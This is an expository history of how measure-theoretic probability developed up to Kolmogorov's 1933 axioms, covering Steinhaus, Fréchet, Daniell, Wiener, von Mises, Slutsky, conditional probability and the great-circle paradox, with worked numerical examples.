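In 1923 the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus showed that Borel's law about real numbers and his law about chance are the same law. Some mathematicians in the early 1920s had thought they were two different laws.

Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. An endless run of tosses then gives the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, where the first digit is worth 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. A run that begins heads, tails, heads gives a number that begins 0.101, which is 1/2 + 0 + 1/8 = 5/8. The later tosses can add anything from 0 to 1/8. The runs that begin heads, tails, heads therefore fill the interval from 5/8 to 6/8, and its length, 1/8, is the probability of that beginning. (Some numbers have two binary forms, such as 1/2, which is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…. But these numbers can go in a list like the fractions above, so their total length is 0.)

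Independence also carries over. The first toss is heads for numbers between 1/2 and 1, and the second is heads for numbers between 1/4 and 1/2 or between 3/4 and 1. Each of these sets has total length 1/2. Both tosses are heads for numbers between 3/4 and 1, an interval of length 1/4, which is the product of 1/2 and 1/2. The strong law becomes the statement that the numbers whose binary digits are half ones in the long run have total length 1.

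Steinhaus made the comparison exact with axioms. Wacław Sierpiński had published axioms for Lebesgue's measure in 1918, one of which sets the measure of each interval equal to its length. Steinhaus kept the other axioms and replaced that one with two conditions on an endless game of red or black. The set of all runs has probability 1, and two finite beginnings that differ in only one place have the same probability. For example, there are eight possible beginnings of three rounds, and we can get from any one to any other by changing one round at a time, so each has probability 1/8. This is the length of the matching interval, so the two sets of axioms describe the same structure.

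Steinhaus thus had axioms with countable additivity ten years before Kolmogorov's book, though only for one kind of experiment. He could also reinterpret existing theorems about length as theorems about tossing coins.

### Measures on any set

Lebesgue's measure gives equal lengths equal sizes. In 1913 the Austrian mathematician Johann Radon dropped this restriction and defined integrals for any countably additive assignment of sizes in ordinary space of any finite dimension. Suppose a rod runs from 0 to 1, with half its mass spread evenly along it and the other half in a lump at 1. The average of x² over the mass is half of 1/3 plus half of 1, or 2/3. Radon's method computes this average as a single integral, while older methods used an integral for the spread-out mass and a sum for the lump.

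Fréchet noticed in 1915 that much of Radon's reasoning doesn't depend on the points lying in space. It works for any set, as long as sizes are assigned to the members of a sigma-algebra of its subsets and are countably additive. He wanted to integrate over sets whose "points" are themselves functions, such as the set of all paths a particle might follow. Shafer and Vovk remark that nobody can spread mass or electric charge over a collection of functions, and that we can only imagine spreading probability or frequency there. But Fréchet didn't spell out this connection at the time. The French army had called him up in August 1914, and he spent about two and a half years at or near the front.

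In 1917 the American mathematician Theophil Hildebrandt complained that Fréchet's integral lacked interesting examples. The existing examples were infinite sums or integrals in a finite number of dimensions, which mathematicians could already handle. Fréchet's general theory also covered sets of functions, but nobody had a worked problem for them. In this small episode in the history of the 1933 axioms, the theory came before the applications. But Fréchet did not have to guess what a good theory of integration would look like, because he had taken his definitions and proofs from an integral that mathematicians were using every day.

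One important theorem took longer to generalise. Suppose we measure every group of people by its headcount and by its total income. A group with no members has no income, and we can find any group's income by adding up its members' incomes. In general, if one measure is 0 for every set where another is 0, then under mild conditions we can calculate the first by integrating a density, like each person's income, with respect to the second. Lebesgue proved this for the line in 1904 and for spaces of more dimensions in 1910, and Radon extended it in 1913. Otton Nikodym didn't prove it for abstract sets until 1930, three years before Kolmogorov used it for conditional probability.

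Abstract measures were still a specialist topic when Kolmogorov's book came out in 1933. Stanisław Saks finished a textbook on integration in May of that year. He kept to ordinary space in all eleven chapters and covered abstract sets in a fifteen-page appendix.

### Random paths

Percy Daniell, an Englishman working in Houston, and the American Norbert Wiener supplied the examples that Hildebrandt had missed. Fréchet had used the sizes of sets to define integrals, or averages. In articles from 1918 to 1920, Daniell instead started with averages for a small class of simple functions and extended them to a much larger class. He gave examples with infinitely many dimensions in 1919.

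In a 1921 article, Daniell applied his integral to a particle whose tiny changes of position are independent and follow the normal curve. He seems not to have known that Bachelier and Einstein had already studied this motion, and he did not try to publicise the article. Nobody noticed it until 1973, when the statistician Stephen Stigler found it in a systematic search of old journals.

Wiener knew about Brownian motion and saw that he could apply Daniell's integral to it. He began with quantities that depend on a path's position at only finitely many moments. Suppose a particle starts at 0 and its average squared position equals the time elapsed, so that it is 1/4 at time 1/4 and 1/2 at time 1/2. If we record the path at times 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, the mean of the four squared positions averages 0.625. With a hundred evenly spaced moments the average is 0.505, and it tends to 1/2 as the number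 of moments grows. Daniell's method justifies treating such a limit as the average of a quantity that depends on the whole path, in this case the squared position averaged over all times from 0 to 1.

A probability is an average too. The probability that a path has some property is the average of a quantity that is 1 if the path has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Wiener used this to show that a path is continuous with probability 1 and has a definite speed throughout with probability 0. The second result fits the square-root law that Bachelier and Einstein had found. The particle typically moves 0.1 in a time of 0.01, an average speed of 10, and 0.01 in a time of 0.0001, an average speed of 100. The average speed keeps rising as the time gets shorter, so it never settles on a value.

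According to Shafer and Vovk, students are sometimes puzzled that Wiener could do this rigorously before Kolmogorov had made probability rigorous. He could because his proofs were about integrals, for which he had exact definitions and theorems. He never had to say what a probability is in general, and whether to call one of his averages a probability was a practical matter for him. Mathematicians could therefore be rigorous about at least one hard random process without a general theory of probability, as long as they could translate their question into a part of mathematics that was already sound.

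Wiener's articles were hard to read and attracted few followers in the 1920s. Shafer and Vovk conclude that they contributed little to the development of the 1933 book, and that Borel's work was far more important. Fréchet's general theory did gain examples, but Kolmogorov seems to have adopted the theory for reasons other than those examples.

### Hilbert's call for axioms

In Paris in 1900, Hilbert, who had just published axioms for geometry, presented a list of problems. The sixth was to find axioms for the physical sciences in which mathematics plays an important part, and he put probability and mechanics first. He counted probability as a physical science because it was used in the theory of gases. As his example for probability, he cited lectures on life insurance by Georg Bohlmann, an actuarial mathematician in Göttingen.

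The historian Leo Corry's *David Hilbert and the Axiomatization of Physics (1894-1905)* describes a 1905 course in which Hilbert took two axioms from Bohlmann's 1901 encyclopedia article, which was more precise than the lectures. The axioms were De Moivre's addition and multiplication rules, which Bohlmann had changed from theorems to axioms without changing the calculations. Bohlmann also gave the definition of independence that Kolmogorov later used. Hilbert did not develop Bohlmann's system further in the course, and he remarked that definitions and axioms still overlapped in the theory.

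Hilbert did more with the theory of errors. The theory used three familiar principles: the average of several measurements is the most probable value, errors follow the normal curve, and the best estimate minimizes the sum of the squared errors. Hilbert pointed out that these are equivalent, and that anyone who uses them has to assume one. Earlier mathematicians had tried to prove one without assuming either of the others, which he believed was impossible. Astronomers could calculate as before, but they now knew which assumption they were relying on.

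Hilbert thought that this was the usual order of events in science. In 1905 he told his students that "the edifice of science is not raised like a dwelling" (translated by Corry in *Hilbert's 6th Problem*). Builders lay a house's foundations first, he said, but scientists prefer to get comfortable rooms to walk around in as soon as they can, and strengthen the foundations later, when there are signs that these can't support any more building. Hilbert called this "the right and healthy path of development". In the Paris lecture he had compared the student of foundations to an architect, who must know in detail what a structure is for. Corry concludes that Hilbert saw axioms as a tool for examining well-established theories, and "never the starting point for the creation of new fields of enquiry".

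Hilbert's remark describes consolidation almost exactly, but it is a mathematician's opinion about method and has to be checked against the history. The history of probability supports it, although the need for new foundations arose only after 1900. The existing foundations supported the probability theory of 1900 quite well. The work they could not support, such as the strong law and Wiener's random paths, came over the next twenty-five years. Mathematicians who answered Hilbert's call early could therefore only write down rules that everybody was already using safely.

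Ugo Broggi, a doctoral student of Hilbert's, assumed in his 1907 thesis that an event that is certain to happen has probability 1 and that the probabilities of incompatible events add. Corry credits him with showing that his axioms were consistent, independent and complete, where "complete" meant that the known theorems followed from them. But Broggi also claimed that additivity for two events implies countable additivity, which is false, as the lottery with infinitely many tickets shows. He could not have found the error from his own examples, because he defined probabilities as ratios, either of numbers of cases or of Lebesgue measures, and both kinds of ratio are countably additive. He also could not have tested his system on the strong law of large numbers, which Borel published two years later.

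### Rival systems

Later authors disagreed about what to take as basic. In 1917 the Russian mathematician Sergei Bernstein started from comparisons of how likely propositions are, and used numbers as a convenient scale for the resulting order. One of his axioms covers two pairs of incompatible propositions, A and B, and A₁ and B₁. If A is as likely as A₁ and B is as likely as B₁, then "A or B" is as likely as "A₁ or B₁". For a fair die this makes "an even number" as likely as "at most three", because each consists of three of the six equally likely results. The probability can therefore depend only on the fraction 3/6, and Bernstein set it equal to that fraction. Kolmogorov listed Bernstein's article in his bibliography, but hardly anyone outside Russia could read it.

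The Austrian-born mathematician Richard von Mises made frequencies basic instead. In 1919 he based probability on what he called a Kollektiv, an infinite sequence of outcomes that meets two conditions:

1. The share of each outcome tends to a fixed number as the sequence gets longer. This number is the outcome's probability.
2. The share tends to the same number in any subsequence that we select without knowledge of the future. When we decide whether to include the next outcome, we may use all the earlier ones.

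The endless sequence heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on meets the first condition, since the share of heads tends to 1/2. It fails the second, because selecting every toss that follows a tail gives only heads. A gambler who bet on heads after each tail would always win. In a Kollektiv, a gambler can't improve the odds by choosing when to bet, so waiting for three tails in a row before betting on heads doesn't help.

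Von Mises derived the usual rules of probability from operations on Kollektivs, such as merging two outcomes into one, which adds their shares. His definition made true what Borel had to prove about frequencies. But it also tied every probability to an infinite sequence and left the meaning of "any subsequence" vague. Several mathematicians took up the idea, but the most prominent ones in Göttingen and Paris were hostile or indifferent. Later work showed that even the second condition fails to rule out some betting strategies.

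In 1922, the Russian statistician Evgeny Slutsky pointed out that independent trials have properties beyond their limiting frequencies. A sequence that begins with a million heads and then behaves like a fair coin has the same limiting share of heads as any other fair sequence, but we would be astonished to see it. Slutsky wanted to remove frequencies, equally likely cases and even the word "probability" from the mathematics. He proposed to assign each case a number, called a "valence", and to require only that the valences of a case's subcases add up to the valence of the case. Probabilities from equally likely cases, finite frequencies and limiting frequencies were three interpretations of these numbers.

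Slutsky's calculus is very close in spirit to the 1933 axioms, which also leave the meaning of the numbers open. Kolmogorov said in 1948 that Slutsky was the first to give "the right picture" of the purely mathematical content of the theory. But Slutsky only sketched the calculus, and without an abstract integral he had no general way to define an expectation.

By 1932 other people were close to Kolmogorov's system. At a congress in Zürich that year, the Polish mathematician Stanisław Ulam announced that he and Zbigniew Łomnicki had constructed a probability for an infinite sequence of independent experiments, each of which could have any set of outcomes. Their axioms used a sigma-algebra and a countably additive measure with a total of 1. They differed from the axioms of a modern probability space mainly by also requiring that every single outcome be an event and that every subset of an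 event of probability 0 be an event.

Cantelli also published an abstract theory in 1932. He started from a set of points with a measure, such as a region of a surface, and avoided empirical words like "event" and "independence". He called two sets "multipliable" if the measure of their overlap was the product of their measures. He noted that much of probability theory, including Bernoulli's theorem, could be developed at this level. But he relied on existing measures for geometrical figures and did not develop an abstract theory of measure. Shafer and Vovk don't count Cantelli's theory as a source for the 1933 book, because Kolmogorov had already gone further, but they think it shows that the project "was in the air".

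### Kolmogorov before 1933

Kolmogorov first became known for his work in pure analysis. At 19 he constructed an integrable function whose Fourier series (its expansion into waves) diverges almost everywhere. His first article on probability, which he wrote with Aleksandr Khinchin in 1925, was about infinite sums of random terms. Khinchin and Kolmogorov showed that an infinite sum of independent random terms converges with probability 1 if the sum of their averages and the sum of their variances both converge. For example, the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, but if a separate toss of a fair coin decides the sign of each term, the series converges with probability 1. Each term then has an average of 0, and the variances 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on have a finite sum.

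The convergence of a series with random terms is another event that no finite number of tosses can decide. To give it a probability in 1925, the authors turned the random terms into functions on the interval from 0 to 1, much as Steinhaus had done. For a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, they would cut the interval at 0.6 for the first toss, then cut the two pieces at 0.36 and 0.84 for the second. The four resulting pieces have lengths of 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, which are the probabilities of the four results. Every question about the random terms then became a question about Lebesgue measure. This worked, but the interval has nothing to do with coins, and Shafer and Vovk think that dissatisfaction with this detour must have been one reason for writing the 1933 book.

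In his next article on such sums, dated 24 December 1926, Kolmogorov stopped using the interval and worked directly with probabilities. But he assumed only finite additivity, so he could not derive the probability of convergence and had to define it as a limit. He took the probability that the part of the sum between the nth term and the Nth stays below some small margin, then let N go to infinity, then n, and finally let the margin shrink to zero. He would have needed a similar definition for every other event that involves infinitely many terms.

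Fifteen days later, on 8 January 1927, Kolmogorov dated a short essay on a general theory of measure, and he published it in 1929. It has no proofs and doesn't cite Fréchet, Steinhaus or Slutsky, although Shafer and Vovk think that Slutsky inspired it. A measure in this essay assigns non-negative numbers to some of the subsets of a set. Given two non-overlapping sets and their union, if any two of the three have a measure, the third must have one too, and the union's measure must be the sum of the other two.

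Kolmogorov kept the conditions this weak to include examples that are not countably additive. One is the density of a set of whole numbers, which is the share of the numbers from 1 to n that belong to the set, in the limit as n grows. The even numbers have density 1/2 and the multiples of 3 have density 1/3. The multiples of 6, which belong to both sets, have density 1/6 = 1/2 × 1/3, so the two sets are independent in the same sense as two coin tosses. But each single number has density 0, so density fails countable additivity in the same way as the infinite lottery.

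For probability, Kolmogorov suggested stronger conditions. The measure should be countably additive, and the sets that have a probability should form a field. Infinite combinations of events have unique probabilities only under these conditions, and mathematicians needed such probabilities for arguments about events such as convergence. His reason for requiring countable additivity came from his own work, in which he had just seen the problems that arise without it. The essay also defines an integral on abstract sets, conditional probability as a ratio, and independence.

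The mathematical core of the 1933 book was already in place four years earlier. Kolmogorov said much later that only two things were missing: the set-theoretic treatment of conditional probability and the theory of distributions in infinite products. Shafer and Vovk add that he had not yet given the abstract theory the name "probability". In 1927 he still treated probability as one example of a measure among several.

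Over the next few years Kolmogorov proved some of the strongest known theorems about long runs. In 1929 he published a general version of Khinchin's law of the iterated logarithm. For a fair coin tossed n times, the law concerns the gap between the number of heads and n/2. As the tosses continue, the gap keeps coming back to about √(½ n log log n), but exceeds it by any fixed percentage only finitely often. After a million tosses, this boundary is about 1,146 heads above or below n/2. In 1930 he extended the strong law to independent quantities whose variances may differ. Having proved several of the hardest theorems himself, he knew what they required, and Shafer and Vovk argue that these results gave him the grounds and the authority to say in 1933 that his axioms were enough for what probability theory had achieved.

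Kolmogorov first used Fréchet's framework freely in an article dated July 1930 and published in 1931. The article was about systems that change at random and whose future depends only on their present state. Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7 if today is rainy and 0.4 if today is dry. If it rains today, the probability of rain in two days is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61, because tomorrow may be rainy or dry. Kolmogorov wrote the same relation for any set of states and any two lengths of time. When the states form a continuum, such as the positions of a particle, the sum over tomorrow's weather becomes an integral over all intermediate states. Fréchet's integral covers every case.

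The article cites Bachelier but not Wiener, and it gives no probabilities for whole paths. Kolmogorov needed only the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Mathematicians began to study his equation as soon as the article appeared and worked on it for fifty years.

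## What was new in the 1933 book?

Much of Kolmogorov's 62-page book was familiar to specialists, as he acknowledged, but in the preface he listed three points that he thought were outside their usual range: probabilities on spaces with infinitely many dimensions, rules for differentiating and integrating expectations, and "especially" the theory of conditional probabilities and expectations. He added that these new problems had arisen, of necessity, from "some perfectly concrete physical problems".

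He had worked on some of these problems with the physicist Mikhail Leontovich, and one concerned the average size of an area connected with Brownian motion. Suppose a drop of ink leaves a round stain with a radius of 1 or 2 centimetres, with equal probability. The average area is (π + 4π)/2 = 2.5π square centimetres. We can also calculate this point by point. The ink always covers the inner disc, which has an area of π, and half the time it also covers the surrounding ring, which has an area of 3π, so the average is π + 3π/2, again 2.5π. Kolmogorov used his rule for integrating expectations to justify the point-by-point method for any random region with a measurable area, so we can find the average area knowing only the probability that the region covers each point. Shafer and Vovk think that his rules for expectations were neither surprising as mathematics nor important philosophically,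 so the case for the book's originality rests more on the other two points.

### Infinitely many quantities at once

Suppose again that the probability of rain is 0.7 after a rainy day and 0.4 after a dry one. If today is rainy, the next three days will be rainy, rainy and dry with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. We can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of weather in this way. But to define the probability that the share of rainy days tends to 4/7, we need a single probability on the set of all infinite weather sequences that agrees with all the finite calculations.

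Kolmogorov's consistency theorem guarantees that there is one. It applies to any collection of random quantities with real values (here, 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one). Suppose we have a joint distribution for every finite group of them. These distributions must meet two conditions:

1. The order in which we list the quantities makes no difference.
2. If we ignore some of the quantities in a group, we are left with the distribution already given for the smaller group.

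In the weather example, ignoring tomorrow means adding the probability of rain on both days to the probability of a dry tomorrow followed by rain. The sum, 0.61, must equal the probability of rain in the distribution for the second day alone. If both conditions hold, exactly one countably additive probability on the infinite product agrees with all the finite distributions.

Checking pairs is not enough to show that a joint distribution exists. Suppose someone claims that three coins are all fair and that any two of them always land differently. Each pair is possible on its own, and every pair gives each coin the same probabilities. But each coin has only two sides, so at least two of the three must match, and no joint distribution for all three can satisfy the claim.

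Most of the proof concerns Axiom VI. Kolmogorov took a shrinking sequence of events, each of which depends on finitely many quantities, and supposed that their probabilities never fall below some positive number L. He had to show that at least one outcome belongs to all of them. He did this in four steps:

1. Inside each event, choose a slightly smaller one that restricts its quantities to a closed and bounded set. Make the losses of probability so small that together they stay below L.
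2. The first n smaller events then still have positive probability in common, so we can choose an outcome that belongs to all n of them. Do this for every n.
3. From this sequence of outcomes, select a subsequence in which each quantity tends to a limit.
4. These limits make up an outcome that belongs to every event in the original sequence, because a closed set contains the limits of its own points.

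The third step relies on the fact that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. A 1948 counterexample showed that the theorem doesn't hold for arbitrary sets of outcomes.

Daniell had come very close to this theorem in an article of September 1919. He started from a distribution function with infinitely many variables, and the mathematicians who published as Nicolas Bourbaki later judged that his article already contained the essential mathematics. The Danish mathematician Børge Jessen rediscovered the result in 1929, and learned of Daniell's article just in time to acknowledge it in a footnote. Joseph Doob, an American who later built much of modern probability theory on Kolmogorov's axioms, guessed that Kolmogorov didn't know of Daniell's article in 1933 either. In 1948, Kolmogorov and his colleague Boris Gnedenko still claimed the construction as a Soviet achievement.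 Ignorance was a less plausible excuse by then, because Wiener and Jessen had both pointed out Daniell's priority in 1935.

Kolmogorov's version was more general than Daniell's in one way. It covered uncountable collections of quantities, such as the positions of a particle at every moment of an hour, as well as the sequences that Daniell's covered. But this brought little practical gain. Kolmogorov pointed out that the resulting sigma-algebra leaves out many simple events, such as the particle staying below a certain height for the whole hour. He recommended reformulating problems to use only countably many quantities whenever possible.

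The theorem was newer to probability theory than to mathematics. Shafer and Vovk point out that Daniell was not thinking about probability when he proved his version. Ulam had announced a similar construction in 1932, but only for independent experiments. The 1933 theorem guaranteed that a probability space existed for a whole random sequence, given consistent probabilities for its finite stretches, even if its terms depended on one another. Probabilists no longer had to represent the sequence by lengths on an interval, as Khinchin and Kolmogorov had done in 1925.

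### Conditional probability as a random variable

The elementary formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so it fails if that probability is 0. Such conditions are common. If a thermometer reading can be any real number in some range, each exact reading usually has probability 0, but people still want to know how likely rain is at a given temperature.

Kolmogorov approached the problem through an experiment that reveals something about the outcome. The experiment divides the set of outcomes into pieces, and its result is the piece containing the actual outcome. If a fair coin is tossed twice and the experiment is to look at the first toss, the pieces are {HH, HT} and {TH, TT}. Let B be the event that at least one toss is heads. B has probability 1 if the first toss is heads and 1/2 if it is tails. Kolmogorov treated these two numbers as the values of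 one random variable, which is 1 at HH and HT and 1/2 at TH and TT. Its expectation is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, the ordinary probability of B.

For infinitely many pieces he kept this averaging property and made it the definition. Suppose an experiment reveals the value of some quantity u. The conditional probability of B given u is a random variable that depends only on u and satisfies

average of P(B | u) over the outcomes with u in A = P(B | u is in A)

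for every set A of values of u that has positive probability. The right-hand side involves no division by 0, so the elementary formula applies to it.

For example, suppose we choose a point at random in a square with sides of length 1. Let x be its distance from the left side, and let B be the event that the point lies below the diagonal that rises from the lower left corner. A vertical line at x has a fraction x of its length below the diagonal, which suggests that P(B | x) = x. We can check this on the strip between x = 0.2 and x = 0.4. The strip has an area of 0.2, and the part below the diagonal has an area of 0.06. So P(B | x is in the strip) = 0.06/0.2 = 0.3, which is also the average of x over the strip. The same check works for any other vertical strip.

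We could guess the answer in this example. In general, we need to know that a suitable random variable exists, and Kolmogorov proved this with a theorem about densities that Nikodym had published in 1930, now called the Radon–Nikodym theorem. For a fixed event B, each set A of values of u has two probabilities, the probability that u is in A and the probability that B occurs and u is in A. The second can't be larger than the first, so it is 0 whenever the first is 0. By the theorem, the second therefore has a density with respect to the first, and this density is the conditional probability of B given u. In the same way, a group's total income has a density with respect to its headcount, which is each person's income.

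The definition doesn't fix every value of a conditional probability. In the square, we could change P(B | x) from 0.3 to 0.9 at the single point x = 0.3 without changing the average over any strip. Two versions of a conditional probability can therefore differ, but only on a set of probability 0. Kolmogorov showed that the basic rules, such as that a conditional probability lies between 0 and 1, also hold except perhaps on a set of probability 0.

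The mathematics here was Nikodym's, but Shafer and Vovk credit Kolmogorov with being the first to define conditional probability this way, and they see in it a substantial philosophical change. When we use De Moivre's multiplication rule to find the probability of two aces, we look at the pack to get the probability of a second ace, and then multiply. Earlier authors thought of conditional probabilities in this way, as something to look for in the world. In the 1933 book the probabilities of joint events come first, and conditional probabilities follow from them by definition. (A card player can go on counting the pack, of course, and will get the same answer.)

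### The great-circle paradox

Bertrand's puzzle about points on a sphere shows why the definition refers to a whole experiment rather than to one isolated condition. The puzzle is to find the probability that two points M and M′, chosen at random on the surface of a sphere, are less than 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) apart.

Bertrand calculated in two ways the probability that two random points on a sphere, M and M′, lie within 10 minutes of arc of each other. He first compared areas. Wherever M is, the points within 10 minutes of it form a small cap that covers about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ of the sphere. He then compared arcs. M and M′ lie on a great circle, a circle that divides the sphere into two equal halves. By symmetry it should make no difference which great circle through M it is, so suppose that we know it. It consists of 2,160 arcs of 10 minutes each, and M′ is close enough to M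 only if it lies in one of the two arcs next to M. This gives a probability of 2/2,160, or about 9.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is more than 400 times as large as the first. Bertrand considered both answers equally valid and concluded that the question was badly posed.

Borel explained in 1909 that the calculation with arcs is wrong if equal areas of the sphere are equally likely to contain M′. A great circle has no area, so the probability that M′ lies exactly on it is 0, and we have to consider a thin bundle of great circles through M instead. These circles are furthest apart 90 degrees from M, so the bundle covers more area there than close to M, and M′ is more likely to be in that part of it.

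If M is the Earth's North Pole, the great circles through M run along the meridians. Meridians one degree apart cut the surface into 360 wedges, each about 111 kilometres wide at the equator but only about 320 metres wide 10 minutes of arc from the pole. Each wedge contains 1/360 of the Earth's surface and 1/360 of the polar cap within 10 minutes of the pole. The cap's share of a wedge is therefore 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, the same as its share of the whole Earth. Thinner wedges give the same share, so Borel's method agrees with the calculation from areas.

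We can find the whole distribution along a meridian in the same way. The width of a thin wedge at latitude φ is proportional to cos φ. The probabilities along a meridian from the South Pole to the North Pole must add up to 1, so the density of the latitude is

½ cos φ

With this density, the point lies between 30 degrees south and 30 degrees north with probability 1/2. A uniform distribution along the meridian would give 1/3.

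But the equator is also a great circle. If we learn that a point is on the equator, every longitude is equally likely, because a thin band around the equator has the same width all the way round. Datta (2026) points out that we can rotate the sphere so that the equator becomes a meridian, and the same circle then seems to have both a uniform and a non-uniform distribution.

Kolmogorov concluded that we can't condition on an isolated hypothesis of probability 0. A circle on a sphere has a conditional distribution only as one member of a division of the sphere. An experiment that reveals the longitude divides the sphere into meridians, each with density ½ cos φ at latitude φ, while one that reveals the latitude divides it into parallels, each with a uniform distribution. Bertrand treated equal arcs of a great circle as equally probable, which would be right for a thin band of constant width,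 but his circle belonged to a bundle of circles through a point M.

Kolmogorov's explanation is more general than Borel's and makes explicit that the answer depends on what else the experiment could have revealed. But Borel also considered how someone would make the measurement. For instance, when an observer finds the longitude from the stars, the same error in the angle corresponds to a wider strip of ground at the equator than near the poles.

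In 1959 the French mathematician Paul Lévy gave an example that shows why Borel's extra demand is useful. We choose a number at random between 0 and 1, and put two numbers in the same class if their difference is a rational number. The members of each class can be written as a list, so the class has length 0. Under Kolmogorov's definition, the chosen number is still uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 even when we know its class, so the class has a conditional probability of 0 even though we know it contains the number. Borel could have refused to condition on the class, because no real measurement comes close to revealing it.

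### From probabilities to experience

The axioms leave open what a probability is, so somebody has to explain how the theory applies to dice and insurance. Kolmogorov gave this two pages and told readers who were interested only in the mathematics that they could skip them. He began with a set of conditions that can be repeated any number of times, such as tossing a coin twice. In some cases, which he didn't try to specify, we may assume that an event has a probability P(A) with two properties:

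- **Principle A:** if we repeat the conditions many times, we can be practically certain that the share of repetitions in which the event occurs will be close to P(A).
- **Principle B:** if P(A) is very small, we can be practically certain that the event won't occur in a single repetition.

Principle B is a version of what later authors called Cournot's principle, after the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot. In 1843 Cournot compared events of vanishingly small probability to a heavy cone balancing on its tip, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. According to Shafer and Vovk, he seems to have been the first to state that probability theory has meaning in the world only by ruling out such events. Borel, Lévy and the Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov all supported some form of the principle. Borel proposed treating a probability of 10⁻⁶ as negligible on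 a human scale and one of 10⁻⁵⁰ as negligible on a cosmic scale.

The principle was unpopular in Germany, where the textbook author Emanuel Czuber objected that an event can happen however small its probability. This is true. Whenever we toss a coin 100 times, we get a sequence whose probability was only about 8 in 10³¹. So the principle has to be restricted to events that we single out in advance. With this restriction, it describes how statisticians test a hypothesis. They reject the hypothesis if a result they chose beforehand occurs and that result had a tiny probability under the hypothesis.

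Principle A almost follows from Principle B. By Bernoulli's theorem, the share of trials in which an event happens is unlikely to be far from its probability in a long series of independent trials. If we regard the whole series as one big experiment, we can use Principle B to expect a share close to the probability. But this assumes that the trials are independent and that Principle B also works for the big experiment. Shafer and Vovk quote a later warning by Kolmogorov that we need some reason to think the particular case has "no special features".

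Kolmogorov also needed Principle A before he had any axioms from which to prove Bernoulli's theorem, because he used it to justify Axioms III to V by comparing probabilities with frequencies. He called this argument an "empirical deduction", though he claimed only that the axioms were "natural" or "appropriate". Hadamard and Lévy had used equally likely cases to motivate the rules of probability and Cournot's principle to connect them with the world. Kolmogorov kept Cournot's principle for that purpose but motivated the rules with frequencies instead of equally likely cases.

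Kolmogorov credited much of this account to von Mises but didn't adopt his Kollektivs. In a 1939 letter to Fréchet, he explained that only a finite version of the idea would reflect experience truthfully, and that he didn't think such a version could be made rigorous. Shafer and Vovk suspect that he named von Mises rather than Borel or Lévy partly out of political caution, since Borel and Lévy also wrote about subjective probability, which was risky to endorse in the Soviet Union. But they think his respect for von Mises was sincere, because Kolmogorov returned to the same ideas in the 1960s.

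Kolmogorov also spelled out the limits of the two principles. An event with probability 0 isn't necessarily impossible, because it may still occur once in a long series of trials. And many statements that are each practically certain may not all be true. If each of 1,000 independent predictions has a probability of 0.999, the probability that they all come true is only about 0.37.

The argument from frequencies does not justify Axiom V, which gives countable additivity. Fréchet had debated countable additivity with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1930, but Kolmogorov adopted it as a convenient restriction. He wrote that many of the events in a sigma-algebra are "merely ideal events to which nothing corresponds in the outside world". One example is the event that the share of heads tends to 1/2 in an endless run of tosses. We can use such events safely in a calculation because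 the extended probability agrees with the original one on every event in the original field. If the calculation leads to the probability of an observable event, the result can't contradict the probability that event already had.

### Taking over the name

Kolmogorov's third axiom assigns each event a number that "is called the probability". Slutsky had avoided the word in 1922, proposing to call his numbers valences, and in the 1929 essay Kolmogorov had treated probability as only one kind of measure. On that earlier view, probability theory had its own foundations and could borrow from a more general, abstract theory. In the 1933 book, the abstract theory was itself probability theory, and the classical definition became one way of choosing the numbers.

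Shafer and Vovk call this a rhetorical achievement with lasting consequences. I think the practical consequences were at least as important. If any measure with a total of 1 is a probability, a theorem about such measures applies to dice, random paths and anything else that satisfies the axioms, without a new proof for each kind of experiment or a translation into lengths. The two pages on experience helped to justify the change of name. They stayed so close to what Borel, Chuprov and Lévy had written that the three could hardly object.

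Kolmogorov asked why probability theory should be a separate subject if it is part of measure theory. His answer was independence, the idea behind most of the classical theorems from Laplace to Bernstein. Mathematicians working on general measure theory had no special interest in independence. Kolmogorov also thought that explaining when we may treat real events as independent was one of the most important problems in the philosophy of science, but he left it out of the book.

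### How original was the book?

Fréchet, who in 1937 credited Kolmogorov with saying that nothing more was needed, doubted that he wanted to claim any other achievement in the axiomatic theory. The mathematician Willy Feller had written in a 1934 review that the book constructed the theory "with no gaps and in the greatest generality", and for the first time integrated it systematically with abstract measure theory. They both valued the book for its completeness. This is a real contribution, though a different one from inventing the parts. (As a claim about the future it was too optimistic, because some of the definitions soon needed repair.)

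Fréchet was hardly a neutral judge, since Kolmogorov had built on his integral and Fréchet was writing a longer book on the same subject, which appeared in 1937 and 1938. Shafer and Vovk also have a stake in the question. They consider the mathematics in Kolmogorov's book a synthesis and its real originality "rhetorical and philosophical", but they also promote a rival foundation for probability that starts from betting games, which looks more attractive if measure theory was only one of several reasonable choices. Still, much of their case rests on dates that anyone can check, such as those of Daniell's and Nikodym's articles, and Kolmogorov's preface supports a good deal of it.

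In *Kolmogorov's measure theoretic probabilities*, the philosopher Jan von Plato (2012) describes Kolmogorov's book as the symbol of modern probability theory and reports that people see 1933 as a turning point that made earlier work redundant. This describes the book's reputation and is compatible with a gradual history. The text is a chapter of von Plato's 1994 book *Creating Modern Probability*, which Shafer praised in a review for showing how the measure-theoretic approach emerged over the first third of the century. The MAA reviewer, who found Kolmogorov's preface too modest, argues that the 1933 book goes well beyond observing that a probability is a measure and an expectation is an integral. That is true of the consistency theorem and the chapter on conditional probability. But Daniell had already proved most of what was needed for the theorem, and if Doob guessed correctly, Kolmogorov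 rediscovered Daniell's result without knowing it.

The treatment of conditional probability was arguably the newest part of the book. Ulam and Łomnicki announced very similar axioms in 1932 and published them in 1934, so mathematicians would probably have had something like Kolmogorov's axioms within a year or two even without his book. But Ulam and Łomnicki's axioms didn't include a definition of conditional probability. Kolmogorov supplied one using Nikodym's theorem, which was then only three years old.

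## What did the axioms make possible afterwards?

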